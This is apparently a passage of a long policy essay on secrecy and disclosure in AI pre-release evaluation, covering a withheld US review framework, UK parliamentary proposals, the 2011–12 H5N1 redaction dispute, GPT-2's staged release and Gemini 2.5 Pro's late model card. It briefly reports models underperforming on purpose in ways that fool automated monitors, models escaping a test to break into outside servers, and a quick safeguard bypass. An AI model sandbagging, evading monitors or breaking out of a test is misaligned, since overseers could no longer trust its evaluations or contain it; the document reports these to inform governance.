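It is also hard to know how voluntary the framework is. According to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a directive under export-control powers in June, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 was then restored only for government-approved partners, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. After this, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

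### The records request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four federal agencies on 7 August, asking for the framework. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and what legal authority the government relied on. It sued the agencies on 1 September after they produced no records, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks, so the government might apply the framework several times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

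The White House's science office soon released 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with the AI commentator Gary Marcus. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey redaction boxes. Marcus found that the documents revealed almost nothing except that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had been involved in the discussions.

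Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the government's next response, a letter sent on 30 October. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request by then. The government found 30 matching records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

It did, however, have to list them:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
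- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in total, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The list reveals a few facts that the White House had not announced, including the framework's title and length. It also cites a legal ground for each record. In that respect it is more useful than the public summaries under the EU code, which don't have to describe what was removed.

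The government's grounds for withholding the framework itself are national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and internal discussions. The national security ground is odd because the Freedom of Information Act limits it to properly classified information, and the official in August had spoken of the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified some or all of the document later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. A judge can settle such questions by reading the withheld records in private, much as an external reviewer reads the restricted version of a developer's report. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

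### The argument for secrecy

The White House has not published a full defence of its decision, but the argument for secrecy would go something like this:

1. If the government publishes its tests, developers can train their models to pass them.
2. Some tests draw on classified knowledge.
3. Companies share more with a government that keeps their information confidential.
4. So the government should keep the framework secret.

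The premises are all plausible, but they support keeping particular things secret, and the framework doesn't seem to be one of them.

A developer that has the test questions can spoil the test by training its model on them. The UK institute therefore withholds the details of high-risk tasks but publishes the topics and scores. Even the topics might help a developer cheat, because they show which subjects to target if it wants a model to do badly on purpose. The institute reports that models can do this on dangerous tasks when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The American government, however, has given its framework to the companies whose models it reviews. If the framework would help someone prepare for the tests, the companies with the strongest motive to do so already have it, so withholding it from the public does not prevent this kind of cheating.

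Classified knowledge is a better reason for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon might reveal something about nuclear weapons, and even the score that counts as dangerous could be a clue. The UK institute has published overall results on biology, chemistry and hacking, but that doesn't show it would be safe to do the same for tests built on more sensitive secrets, and it may not be. However, the executive order already makes the benchmarks classified, and Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for them. It wants to know how the review works, who takes part, and how the government chooses trusted partners. A rule about how long a review lasts, or who signs it off, would probably not need to contain weapons secrets.

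The remaining premise, confidentiality, is probably the strongest. The UK institute "has no statutory power", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, so it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It has still tested more than 30 systems and published results from them, so companies evidently don't refuse to cooperate with every tester that publishes.

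Companies might well share less if the UK institute named the model whose safeguards lasted ten minutes. The institute may have to keep companies anonymous to get access, in which case the British example supports withholding their names and private data. It could also support withholding some of the American emails, since the government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists. But publishing the government's own rules would not reveal a company's trade secrets. And after the June directive, the American government has less need than the UK institute to withhold information in order to get companies to cooperate.

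The government claims that it can't separate out anything fit for release from the seven pages, which may mix sensitive material with everything else. Even if that is right, it could write a public version that leaves out the thresholds and the company information. Developers in California already have to do something similar with their own risk assessments.

### Whether the government treats companies equally

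The main argument against a secret standard is that nobody outside the government can check whether officials applied it evenly. Protect Democracy points out that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that a company left out of the trusted partners can't find out why. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had chosen its partners for good security reasons or as a favour to its friends.

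Suppose two companies submit models, and each model completes 14 of the same 20 secret hacking tasks. The government clears one for general release after 12 days. It keeps the other for the full 30 days and then limits it to trusted partners. The different treatment could be fair if the rules take account of safeguards and the first company's are much stronger. Someone who knew both scores but not the rules couldn't tell whether the government had favoured the first company.

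Publishing the framework would not be enough to prove equal treatment, because readers still wouldn't know the scores. But it would let an inspector or a congressional committee with access to the results say whether officials had followed the published rules. It would also let outside researchers see whether the review covers known dangers. In July, for instance, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy notes that the researchers now working on this problem can't find out whether the government tests for it.

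Funding is also a practical reason to want some evidence that the review is thorough. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the UK institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's. Other agencies may do much of the American testing, and do it well, but the public has no way to know.

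The UK institute's anonymous results would also fail this test of fairness, because readers can't see whether the institute examined every developer's models equally hard. This matters less in Britain because the institute can't stop a release or decide who gets early access. It would matter much more if the institute's findings had legal consequences, which is roughly what a parliamentary committee has proposed.

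### What the Commons committee recommended

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British protections against dangerous AI, several of which concern evidence. The committee values the UK institute's work but observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

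On 13 October, the committee had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left over safety. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who responded to them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But they use different thresholds, and each decides for itself whether its model has met them.

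The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session to change this. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a regulator could require independent verification of those claims. Each such system would need an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment, and a new one after any material change in its abilities, safeguards or use. The regulator could delay or ban a release, and pause high-risk training and testing.

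Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The committee also thinks companies, Parliament and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. The American framework almost completely fails to meet that standard.

Keeping the institute separate from the regulator might help preserve the trust it relies on, since companies may be more open with a tester that can't punish them. The benefit could be small, because companies would know that the institute's findings might reach someone who could punish them. But if the government had a legal right of access, it would depend less on companies' openness.

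As Society for Computers & Law describes them, the proposals require someone independent to examine the evidence before release, but it mentions no duty to publish the assessment. The public could see a regulator's decision but very little of the reasoning. Requiring a public version of each assessment, with the reviewer's opinion on any redactions, would fix this.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham supported part of the committee's case on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his principles for an international agreement, including that developers should be open about risks and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, which leaves the decision to them.

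He also made public a letter that the institute had sent him the day before. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, reproduces a passage from it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In that passage, the institute warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, but it stresses how uncertain it is where the process will lead. The public got this warning within about a day of the Prime Minister, so a government can evidently share a serious conclusion about AI quickly when it wants to.

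## The H5N1 influenza papers of 2011 and 2012: a plan for two versions that was abandoned

In 2011, the American government tried a more open arrangement with two scientific papers on influenza. It asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details, and promised a separate system for sharing the details with scientists and health officials. Nobody managed to set up that system, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

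The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as a rough guide to how flu spreads between people. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals. The finding alerted health officials to a possible pandemic, but the experimental details might have helped someone to start one.

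Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. Most of the dates below come from the official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) and from Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first appeared in *Nature*.

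| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2011 | The first board members start to receive the manuscripts |
| 21 November | The board recommends redaction |
| 20 December | The government announces the recommendation and says it is working on a channel for the details |
| 20 January 2012 | Flu researchers pause some H5N1 experiments for 60 days |
| 16–17 February | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favours full publication, after a delay |
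| 29 March | The government issues a new policy on risky biological research |
| 30 March | The board recommends full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously, and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6 |
| 20 April | The government announces that it agrees |
| 2 May | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| June | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |
| January 2013 | The pause in research ends |

### What the board asked for

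The board had never recommended restricting a paper before. In 2005 it reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and advised the journals to publish them in full. This time its members all agreed that the possible harm from publishing the details exceeded the benefits.

Zimmer's *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* reproduces the advice that the journals should leave "experimental details and mutation data that would enable replication" out of the public version. They should also add passages on the purpose of the research, its possible benefits to public health and the safety precautions. The advice was not binding, and the government had no power to stop either journal from publishing.

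The board wanted some people to have the full details, because flu laboratories could use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government said it was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors agreed to consider leaving out data only if there was a way to share it with the relevant researchers and health officials. *Science* wanted to see a written plan. So if the government couldn't provide the restricted version, the journals would probably not agree to publish a redacted one.

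### Who would have chosen the readers

Nobody ever settled who should receive the details. The government spoke of people with appropriate credentials and affiliations, while *Science* wanted them to go to every responsible scientist who asked for them as part of legitimate public health work. A young virologist with a good idea but no post at a flu laboratory might meet the journal's standard but not the government's.

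Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, thought this would matter. He told Zimmer that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem. A list of approved readers would tend to consist of people already working on it.

Participants at the WHO meeting in February asked what the criteria for access would be and which organisation would apply them, but found no workable answer. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) lists further questions, such as who would store the information, how new researchers would apply for access, and what would happen to a reader who passed the information on.

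### Why nobody could build the channel

Export controls were one of the biggest obstacles to the plan. The United States restricts the export of information that could help someone make a weapon, but it exempts basic research that scientists share openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that researchers lose the exemption if they agree to limit access for any reason. Both teams had reluctantly agreed to the board's plan, so American and Dutch export controls applied to the papers while they were on hold.

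When the board met again in March, the two governments had to issue special licences so that the foreign experts at the meeting could read the revised papers. The experts got paper copies and had to give them back. A permanent channel would have needed similar permission for laboratories all over the world. It might also have needed permission for foreign scientists working in American laboratories, because American law treats sharing controlled information with them as an export.

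NIH director Francis Collins told the board that freedom of information laws in other countries, together with the export rules, made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. A health ministry that received the confidential details might have had to release them to anyone who asked.

The plan also created a diplomatic difficulty. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had adopted an agreement under which countries share flu virus samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. H5N1 was circulating in poultry in countries such as Indonesia, where officials saw redaction as the United States withholding information from them. If they had stopped sending samples, the plan would have damaged the surveillance that the restricted version was supposed to help.

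Finally, the details weren't very secret. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the paper. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, said that many flu researchers had already seen both papers. He gave no number, and there seems to be no reliable count. Some participants at the WHO meeting said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because neither team had used novel methods.

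This last reason is weaker than the others, because a redaction that doesn't stop an expert might still stop or slow someone less skilled. The Red Deer Advocate's *high risk take down* reports that Robert Webster, a prominent flu researcher, opposed publishing the details even though he expected them to leak.

Limited access did work on a small scale. At the WHO meeting, participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, and the board's foreign guests did something similar in March. Supervising a few dozen people in a room is much easier than sending continuing updates to laboratories on several continents and keeping them confidential. The government had promised to do the latter and had only a few months to arrange it.

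### The WHO meeting

The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health officials urgently needed the results. But they thought the world might need a system for handling restricted details in future.

They didn't want immediate publication either. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reports that they thought publishing the full papers late would do more for public health than publishing parts of them quickly. They wanted time to explain the research to the public and to review the safety of further work on the viruses.

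Most of the participants were academic flu researchers, who had an obvious interest in publication, and the American officials disagreed with them. After the meeting, the US government stood by the redaction plan but asked the board to review revised versions of the papers.

### The vote in March

The board met at the NIH on 29 and 30 March. Members spent two hours reading the revised papers, then questioned the authors. They also saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and national security officials gave them a classified briefing.

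The NSABB found Kawaoka's paper easier to decide on because his virus was less dangerous. Members disagreed about Fouchier's paper mainly over whether his virus could both spread through the air and cause severe disease. He explained that it did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, which many people hadn't understood from the first version. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the paper did not give anyone an immediate way to cause harm, and that its findings could improve surveillance. The six dissenters thought that the altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the original, and that the paper could help someone misuse it in the near term.

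Even the majority advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread between mammals. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, later wrote that Fouchier had described a further result of this kind at the meeting. The board had approved this paper but was likely to face the same question with the next one.

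It is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to the new evidence. The board's published findings emphasise it. But Michael Imperiale, who voted for publication, told the American broadcaster NPR that the board had learned it would not be possible to share the papers with only some people. That left full publication or none. Berns said more bluntly that "they couldn't make redaction work". In the board's own report in November, however, officials said they had not yet found a mechanism for restricted sharing but were still looking.

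On any of these accounts, no channel for restricted sharing was available when the board voted. A member who thought that flu laboratories needed the details but the public should not have them could no longer vote for that. The 12–6 vote is therefore poor evidence that two-thirds of the board had come to oppose redaction in principle. Acting chair Paul Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

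Outsiders also could not check the new evidence, because some of it was unpublished and some was classified. Osterholm complained that the presentations were one-sided and designed to favour publication. David Relman, another dissenter, said he hadn't had enough time to assess data that had not yet been peer reviewed. Amy Patterson, the board's director at the NIH, disagreed with Osterholm's complaints.

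The NIH was in an awkward position because it had paid for the experiments, managed the board that was judging them, and funded some of the members' research. Imperiale admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending his funder, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that supported much of this research, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". Fauci may well have been right, but a board that depended less on the NIH would not have faced questions about retaliation.

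### The Dutch export permit

After the vote, the Dutch government still held that Fouchier needed an export permit before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. He argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt. He also said the timing mattered because the American journal would have a constitutional right to publish the paper once he had submitted it.

He applied under protest on 24 April, a day after the Dutch government organised a meeting on the subject, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported. The government granted the permit within days, and on 2 May the station quoted him as saying that *Science* had started editing. The permit requirement was the only time a government clearly used a legal power to hold back one of the papers. Everything else had rested on advice and the cooperation of the journals and authors.

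### What came of the delay

The planned redaction achieved very little, because no redacted version ever appeared. The agreement to restrict the papers also triggered export controls, and for a time the researchers couldn't freely discuss their results with colleagues overseas.

The delay was more useful. A little over five months passed between the board's first recommendation and the publication of Kawaoka's paper. In that time the researchers clarified how dangerous their viruses were, and people from countries affected by H5N1 were able to give their views. The board had better information for its second decision than for its first.

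Two other things happened during the delay, though it was probably only partly responsible for them. The first was a research moratorium that began in January 2012, when Fouchier, Kawaoka and other scientists stopped some experiments so that governments and researchers could discuss how to do the work safely. They expected to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The argument over publication had clearly prompted the moratorium, but it continued for months after both papers were published, so it didn't depend on withholding them.

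The American oversight policy of 29 March 2012 required federal agencies to review whether someone could misuse the results of the biological research they funded, and to plan for the risks. The NIH then went through 785 projects involving the pathogens and toxins listed in the policy, and classed 10 of them, including 7 on influenza, as research of concern.

This policy dealt with the one point on which nearly everyone agreed, that the review had come far too late. The board had recommended early checks in 2007, but the government had not put a full system in place. The NIH didn't recognise the danger in the results until the authors had submitted their papers. By then the only choice left was how much to publish, and several people outside the board already knew what it was trying to keep quiet. Keim still saw a weakness in the new policy because it did not require review by anyone without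 a stake in the research.

### Which arguments were borne out

The clearest lesson of the H5N1 case is that the redaction plan was impractical, as its opponents argued. But that lesson applies to a system that officials had to invent in a few months, across borders, for information that was already circulating. The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles, and pointed out that the government already checks the credentials of scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. In March 2012 the board urged the government to build a channel for sharing restricted information before the next case, but in November there still wasn't one.

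Fears about the precedent have held up less well. Racaniello called it very dangerous for biology, and Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, worried about a slippery slope before he decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat. According to a later statement published by the National Academies, the government had asked the board to review only six manuscripts in more than a decade. Over the same period, journals were known to have rejected only two papers over unresolved redaction disputes. Censorship did not become widespread, although scientists may have avoided risky subjects or left out details without telling anyone, which these figures would miss.

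On public health, both sides overstated what they knew. Most of the board expected the details to help laboratories spot dangerous strains. The dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself thought looking for dangerous traits was more important than looking for particular genetic changes, which somewhat weakens the case that every laboratory urgently needed the exact list of changes. Still, laboratories have to learn which changes produce which traits, and that is difficult if papers leave the changes out.

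Osterholm's best argument for redaction was that publication can't be undone: "You can't unring a bell." He was right, but the same argument supports delay, which the WHO group accepted. It doesn't settle how long the delay should last or what should end it. The board suggested one answer in its November 2012 report, where it wrote that it may be right to delay a finding until countermeasures are widely available.

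Supporters of redaction mainly feared that someone would use the papers to make a weapon. No such attack is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that publication was safe. They were worried about an unlikely event with enormous consequences, so a few years without an attack would be expected even if they were right. For the same reason, if the journals had redacted the papers and no attack had followed, that would not have shown that redaction worked.

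*Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks, decided that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers. But *Science*'s editors continued to support an international system for giving such details to people who need them.

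## GPT-2 in 2019 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025: planned and unplanned delay

The delay in publishing the influenza papers gave people time to learn more about the viruses, but nobody had planned it for that purpose. In 2019, OpenAI deliberately used delay to give people time to learn about its language model GPT-2, which it released in four stages over nine months. Six years later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before documenting its safety.

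### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could write several paragraphs that looked close to human work, though often only after a few tries. OpenAI built it in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and wrote the most coherent text.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper and the smallest model but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that fewer would do so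 at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

| 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple tool for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

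In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months. It introduced staged release in its May update. It kept the February promise with its August report, where it said it expected to release the largest model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

### What the partners found

Four outside groups studied the larger models during the delay. Cornell University looked at whether people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the output.

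The Cornell results seem to have had the most direct effect on OpenAI's decision. In an early study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Cornell later tested text from a fully automated process and scored its credibility out of 10. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. Because the largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the next largest, OpenAI was more inclined to release it.

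The Middlebury researchers trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that they could produce propaganda consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never misclassified human writing as machine-generated. An investigator would therefore have reasonable grounds for suspicion if the detector flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts.

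OpenAI also built a detector, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a forum come from GPT-2, and the detector is right about 95% of the posts of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 human ones, so fewer than one in six flagged posts is from GPT-2. OpenAI had estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a usable system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The nine-month delay therefore did not produce a reliable defence, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released the model.

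The partners needed OpenAI's written approval to publish what they found. Their contract, as summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and allowed OpenAI to refuse approval only on safety grounds. That limit is sensible, but almost any finding about misuse could raise a safety concern, and OpenAI decided whether it did. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

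### The replication by two students

In August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, a group at Brown University published its own version of the largest one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that two master's students with no experience of language modelling did the work, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted the code of a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests.

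OpenAI withheld its largest model for nine months, but the public could download a close equivalent after about six. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who replicated it, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Such restraint helps only if everyone who replicates the model shows it, because a single publication ends the secrecy.

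Poor communication made this harder. The Brown group tried several times to contact GPT-2's authors with technical questions and got no answer. OpenAI found it largely impossible to learn how far other groups had got with their replications, and it recommended that AI laboratories talk to each other more about unpublished work.

The Brown students also rebuilt the dataset, which OpenAI never released. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), their substitute became the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023. OpenAI had set no end date for withholding the data, and outsiders in effect decided when a version of it became public.

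### What the nine months bought

The delay produced useful research, and at least one result was directly relevant to a release decision. It is less clear that the research could have stopped a release. In the August post releasing the next model, OpenAI wrote that the evidence about persuasion made it more cautious about releasing language models. Each stage came three months after the last, whether the findings were reassuring or worrying. There was no public instance of the process stopping a release, though OpenAI may have judged correctly each time that the risk was acceptable.

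Norms changed a little. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover held back their own larger models, and AI21 released only a version similar in size to models already public. OpenAI also began work with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, on guidance for publishing risky research. But by November some other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2 without waiting for that guidance, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly as a test case for future developers.

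OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning may therefore have briefly drawn the attention of the people it was worried about, although they seemed to lack the skills to do much harm.

The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the largest GPT-2 model was safe, because potential attackers could not get it for most of the period. It is also weak evidence that the delay prevented any misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they expected staged release to affect mainly less capable attackers.

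The Brown group thought releasing the model offered better protection than withholding it, because large language models were the best available tools for spotting machine-written text. OpenAI's later work partly contradicted this, since its best detector was based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and outperformed a similar-sized detector based on GPT-2. A post on the fast.ai website, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), also made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had been wrong.

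Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He correctly predicted that someone would reproduce the model within a few months, but thought a case with modest stakes was a good one to practise on. He would have favoured a fixed delay if he had expected lawmakers and researchers to deal with the problem by the end of it. That seems the right test for any delay, and GPT-2's passes only in part, because researchers learned something but no new law or reliable detector was in place by November.

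Jack Clark, one of GPT-2's authors, was more cautious when he looked back on it in 2024. In remarks that Willison (2024) quotes, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies. He still supported the GPT-2 project's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

### Withholding a model and withholding a report

OpenAI withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, but in February it published an account of what GPT-2 could do and why the company was worried. The updated report came out with the final model. A developer that delays an evaluation report usually does the opposite, letting people use the model before they can read the evidence about it.

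The GPT-2 delay was useful because OpenAI gave the withheld models to people with specific questions to answer. A developer that delays a report can give the restricted version to such people too.

Replication also limits what withholding a model or a finding can achieve, but repeating a finding is usually much cheaper than rebuilding a model. The Brown students needed about $50,000 worth of computing to rebuild GPT-2. Someone trying to rediscover a weakness in a public model may need only an account and some time, as the UK institute's ten-minute bypass of one model's safeguards suggests.

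Staged release carries over less well to evaluation reports. OpenAI could learn something about how people would use the large version of GPT-2 by watching how they used the small ones, but a developer that publishes half of a report learns much less about what people would do with the other half.

Leaks are possible in either case. Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to offer its Stable Diffusion model through a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

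### Three months or twelve

A public equivalent of the largest GPT-2 took about six months to appear. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This gives a rough idea of how long a finding about a new capability can usefully stay secret.

Suppose a company launches a closed model on 1 March, and its testers have just found a prompting technique that makes the model much better at breaking into computer networks. If the four-month estimate holds, an open-weight model of similar ability will be available around 1 July.

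If the company withholds the technique for three months, it publishes on 1 June. Outside defenders then get a month's notice before attackers can try the technique on a model that no company monitors. If it withholds the technique for 12 months, attackers have eight months to rediscover it on a comparable open-weight model while most defenders still don't know about it. The Frontier Model Forum's example timeline of 12 months for sharing an unpatched vulnerability more widely therefore looks long, at least for techniques that work on many models.

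The estimate describes overall ability, but a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that the open-weight model Kimi K3, though very good, probably lacks the dangerous cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos because it is not at the frontier. If a skill appears only in the very best models, a four-month gap in general ability doesn't show when an open model will acquire it.

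Public benchmarks can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, examined a claim that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Opus 4.6, an older model, on a private software test that developers could not have trained on. If other open models have the same problem, the lag is longer than public scores suggest, and secrecy helps for longer.

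The lag is the wrong measure for many findings because it is unrelated to how long a company takes to fix a filter, how long testers keep using a set of questions, or how long a protocol for growing a pathogen stays dangerous.

The inference therefore works best for general techniques that become more dangerous as better models spread. Even then, the developer has to decide when to start counting the delay. A team that discovers a technique during testing, two months before launch, could withhold it for three months and still publish three months before the equivalent open-weight model appears.

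### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's delay in 2025 was shorter than OpenAI's but less useful to the public. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives 25 March as the day Gemini 2.5 Pro became available to everyone for free. Google called the model its most capable Gemini so far but published no information about safety testing that day.

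On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), critics replied that the missing card broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". The company also said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model family. More detailed results on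 dangerous capabilities followed, including the biology tests that Reed and colleagues later graded.

The risk from a model depends on what it can do and who can use it, and Google had already made the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone. Google's position has some merit, because a developer may change an early version before the final release, and a long report on it could soon be out of date. A short report on the version people were using, followed by a fuller one, would have solved that problem, much as OpenAI had updated its GPT-2 report.

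On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter through PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at the 2024 summit. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), companies that signed the commitments had promised to "publicly report" on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

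Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. However, Google shared that model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

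The dispute is partly about whether a promise to report publicly means reporting by launch. The letter asked Google to set a specific timeline for future reports, which suggests that the signatories saw the lack of a deadline as part of the problem. Without a deadline, a company can publish months after launch and still claim to have kept its promise.

### Why a late report cannot inform the release

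A model's test results can inform the decision to release it even if the report comes later. Google's staff may have had all the important results on 25 March and weighed them carefully. But because the report came out in April, nobody outside the company could check this in March or find a mistake in the reasoning while there was still time to act on it.

Suppose a company launches a model that scored well below human experts on a virology test. Three weeks later, an outside biologist reads the report and finds that a length limit mistakenly cut off many of the model's answers. The company runs the test again, and the model scores above the experts.

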